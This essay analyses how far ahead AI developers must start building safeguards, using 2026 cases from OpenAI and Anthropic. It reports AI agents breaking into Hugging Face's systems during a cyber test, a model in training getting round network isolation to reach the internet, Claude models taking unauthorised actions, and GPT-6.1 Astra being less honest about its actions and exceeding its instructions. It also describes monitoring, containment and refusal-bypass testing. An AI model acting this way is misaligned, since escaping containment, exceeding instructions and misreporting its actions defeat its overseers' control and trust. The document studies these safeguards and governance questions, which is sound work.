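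A test run before RL can't measure how much reliability RL will add, and repeated attempts by the base model give only a rough estimate. Later tests can miss problems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model.

### OpenAI's record with GPT-6 Astra

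OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is the best-documented case of a developer finding, shortly before a planned release, that a model had crossed a threshold. In a separate emergency that July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident led OpenAI to halt some of Astra's training, although Astra was not one of those agents.

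| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Weeks after the July incident | OpenAI pauses RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | OpenAI warns that it can't rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI says that its largest planned RL run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to roll Astra out |

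In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says that the evaluations that led to its warning were from "the past few days" and that it had reached its conclusion the night before. The company paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

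OpenAI needed another 25 days to turn "cannot rule out" into a definite rating, partly because its usual tests were no longer enough. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but the company worried that the model might have seen material about the benchmark's flaws in training. OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while working on them. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it produced working exploit chains for both.

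The choice of M therefore greatly affects the lead time. OpenAI had 27 days before the rollout if we count from the warning, but two if we count from the definite rating. A developer that acts only on a confirmed crossing may have almost no time left, so it makes sense to start counting when it can no longer rule the crossing out.

Even 27 days is much less than the two months in the hypothetical schedule. A classifier that took six months to build would have had to be started by early March, about five months before the warning. OpenAI hasn't published build times for Astra's safeguards, but it had been working on cyber protections since February, when it released its first model rated "High", and says it has strengthened them with every launch since. For Astra it could add to an existing system, which shortens the build time. In the hypothetical update, cutting B from six months to two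 would reduce the lead time from 4.5 months to half a month.

OpenAI also used measures that were quick to apply. It trained Astra to refuse more reliably, and reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed cyber requests in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. Most importantly, it restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group, which takes little time to arrange. Some of the burden fell on legitimate users, since OpenAI expected the launch safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend".

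A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had delayed the model's release by "a certain number of weeks", first because of the pause after the Hugging Face incident and then to take extra time over safety. Because the two-week RL pause followed an accident, it is hard to know how a crossing alone would have affected the schedule. A developer that found the same capability without an accident might have paused for less time or not at all.

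### Deadlines that fall before release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets different safeguard deadlines for its two thresholds. OpenAI won't release a "High" model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A "Critical" model also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

If a model crosses the "Critical" threshold during RL, the safeguards have to be ready when it crosses, before any test can detect the crossing. R is then earlier than M, so the lead time is always longer than the full build time, B. With weekly tests that take five days, it could be up to 12 days longer. Better testing can reduce those extra days but can't bring the lead time below B.

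OpenAI was already training and testing Astra when it issued its warning. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools. OpenAI extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools only after the 7 August finding. Astra may therefore have had "Critical" capability before some of the protections for that level were in place.

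### What containment and monitoring cost

Containment during training limits what the model itself can reach, whereas customer classifiers at release are meant to stop people misusing it. Developers isolate the computers on which models run code from the internet and other internal systems, and keep testing the barriers. Monitoring checks the model's reasoning and actions, and alerts staff who can stop the work.

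OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed for the model use it monitors. If a four-week RL run used all its compute to generate attempts, monitoring would extend it to 4.8 weeks on the same chips. The real delay should be smaller because part of the run is used to update the weights.

Moving work into secure systems may have caused more delay. OpenAI says that meeting its new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to be moved, and OpenAI was prioritizing safety work. By 1 September, it had restarted the largest run but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones.

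These dates suggest roughly how long containment takes to build. OpenAI had an urgent reason to work fast, and it took about a month and a half from the July incident to the restart on 28 August. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training still got round the network isolation and obtained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

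Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after Claude models took unauthorised actions during cyber tests, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). It added a classifier that blocks suspicious actions as they happen, ends the task and notifies a person. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused until staff had reviewed them or improved the classifier. Anthropic could pause environments individually, which is probably cheaper than stopping a whole run, but a model that trains without those tasks may be less skilled.

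### Using a pause to gain time

A pause after the measurement makes the deadline later. If the developer of the hypothetical update delayed its release from month 3 to month 6, the lead time for the classifier would fall from 4.5 months to 1.5. Delaying the whole schedule before training starts doesn't change the lead time, since M and R move together, but it gives staff more time before the deadline.

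Anthropic chose the second approach in November 2026, when it moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security and to set up better protection against theft of model weights. Chief executive Dario Amodei described the delay as proactive rather than a response to a particular risk. It is one of the few safeguarding decisions in 2026 that came before pretraining, when a developer can still change every later stage of development.

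Pauses are costly in a competitive industry. If capability doubles every four months, other developers' models improve by about 8 per cent during a two-week pause. Less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei wrote that holding back models had caused "costly delays". Developers can also withdraw promises to pause. Axios notes that Anthropic once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026. A safeguard plan that works only if the developer pauses may therefore fail because the developer decides not to.

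### Safety cases before an RL run

On 28 September, a week after the second breach of its containment, OpenAI proposed a rule that would set a deadline for safety documentation in advance. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI would like this documentation eventually to meet the standard of a safety case.

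The term "safety case" comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and its definition of development includes training and fine-tuning.

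Under OpenAI's guidelines, the documentation covers three kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team has to respond. The research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. Training stops automatically if staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

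The rule would create a new deadline at the start of RL. Suppose containment takes a month and a half to build, and writing and reviewing the safety case takes another half month. If the developer had to finish this work only by release, the lead time for the hypothetical new model would be 6 − (8 − 2) = 0, so the developer could wait for the measurement before starting. With a deadline at the start of RL, the lead time is 6 − (5 − 2) = 3 months. For the hypothetical update, it rises from half a month to 3.5 months. The rule adds three months in both cases because RL starts three months before release.

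The extra time would be worthwhile because the model may become dangerous during those three months. But the developer then has to write the safety case before anyone can measure the model it covers. The evidence has to come from earlier models, tests of the base model and the strength of the containment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI suggests using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the containment and find weaknesses. Containment that withstands an early checkpoint might still fail against the final model, which will be more capable.

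One solution would be to approve a run only up to a stated level of capability. If a checkpoint test exceeded that level, the developer would have to stop and justify the run again with the new evidence. The word "continuing" in OpenAI's proposal leaves room for this. Each renewal would set another deadline, but the forecast behind it would cover weeks rather than months.

The guidelines also apply only to RL, and don't cover earlier training, internal use or public release. A company could therefore reach the review with a base model that already had hazardous knowledge from pretraining or mid-training, when it would be too late to filter the data. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks the full list would be far better than current practice but wouldn't be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give vetoes to the board and to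 technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management.

No outside authority would enforce the new deadline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets out a risk process that covers externally deployed models and only in some cases internal ones. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be difficult.

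### Reviews between stages

By November OpenAI had extended the idea to the later stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three of them: research, in which models are trained and tested in isolation; internal deployment, in which staff use them for real work; and external deployment. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI had already required an alignment evaluation of Astra before wider use inside the company.

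The company relies on different protections at each stage. During research it assumes it can't yet trust the model's behaviour, so it depends mostly on containment and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. During internal deployment the model can access company systems and some of the internet, so its own behaviour matters more. Anthropic has added a similar checkpoint of its own, a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future models.

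These reviews spread out the deadlines, which may help with planning, because a team whose only deadline is release will be tempted to leave everything until then. OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases. A late review can also stop a release, as it did in September, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because tests found that it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI hoped to run more RL on the same base model, so it would lose the RL but keep the pretraining. Astra's problem was its behaviour, though, and a base model with hazardous knowledge would be much harder to reuse.

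### Does acting later reduce the lead time?

A developer doesn't need to forecast as far ahead for safeguards that it can build quickly and apply late. In the hypothetical schedule, choosing task exclusion instead of a pretraining filter cuts the forecast from nine months to two. The developer can also use evidence about the model it is actually training.

Better evidence also reduces the harm from false alarms. A developer that filters pretraining data because of a nine-month forecast may remove useful biology from a model that would never have reached the threshold. If it excludes RL tasks unnecessarily, it can put them back and train for longer. Waiting for this evidence is particularly attractive for a hazard such as cyber offence, where a data filter would remove knowledge that programmers need.

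The argument fails for safeguards that are slow to build. A release classifier has the same deadline whether the hazard comes from pretraining or RL, so a hazard that appears later leaves less warning. Suppose the dangerous ability in the hypothetical new model came from pretraining and a test could detect it in month 4. The classifier would then need a lead time of 4 − (8 − 6) = 2 months. If the ability appeared only during RL and the developer couldn't measure it until month 6, the lead time would double to 4 months.

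Relying on the safeguard with the shortest lead time is also risky. Task exclusion takes only a month to build, but attack skills may develop from ordinary coding anyway, as they seem to have done to some extent in Claude Opus 5. If the developer finds in month 6 that exclusion hasn't worked, it has only two months until release, and a classifier would take six. To have the classifier ready by release, the developer has to start on it in month 2, before it can know whether exclusion will be enough.
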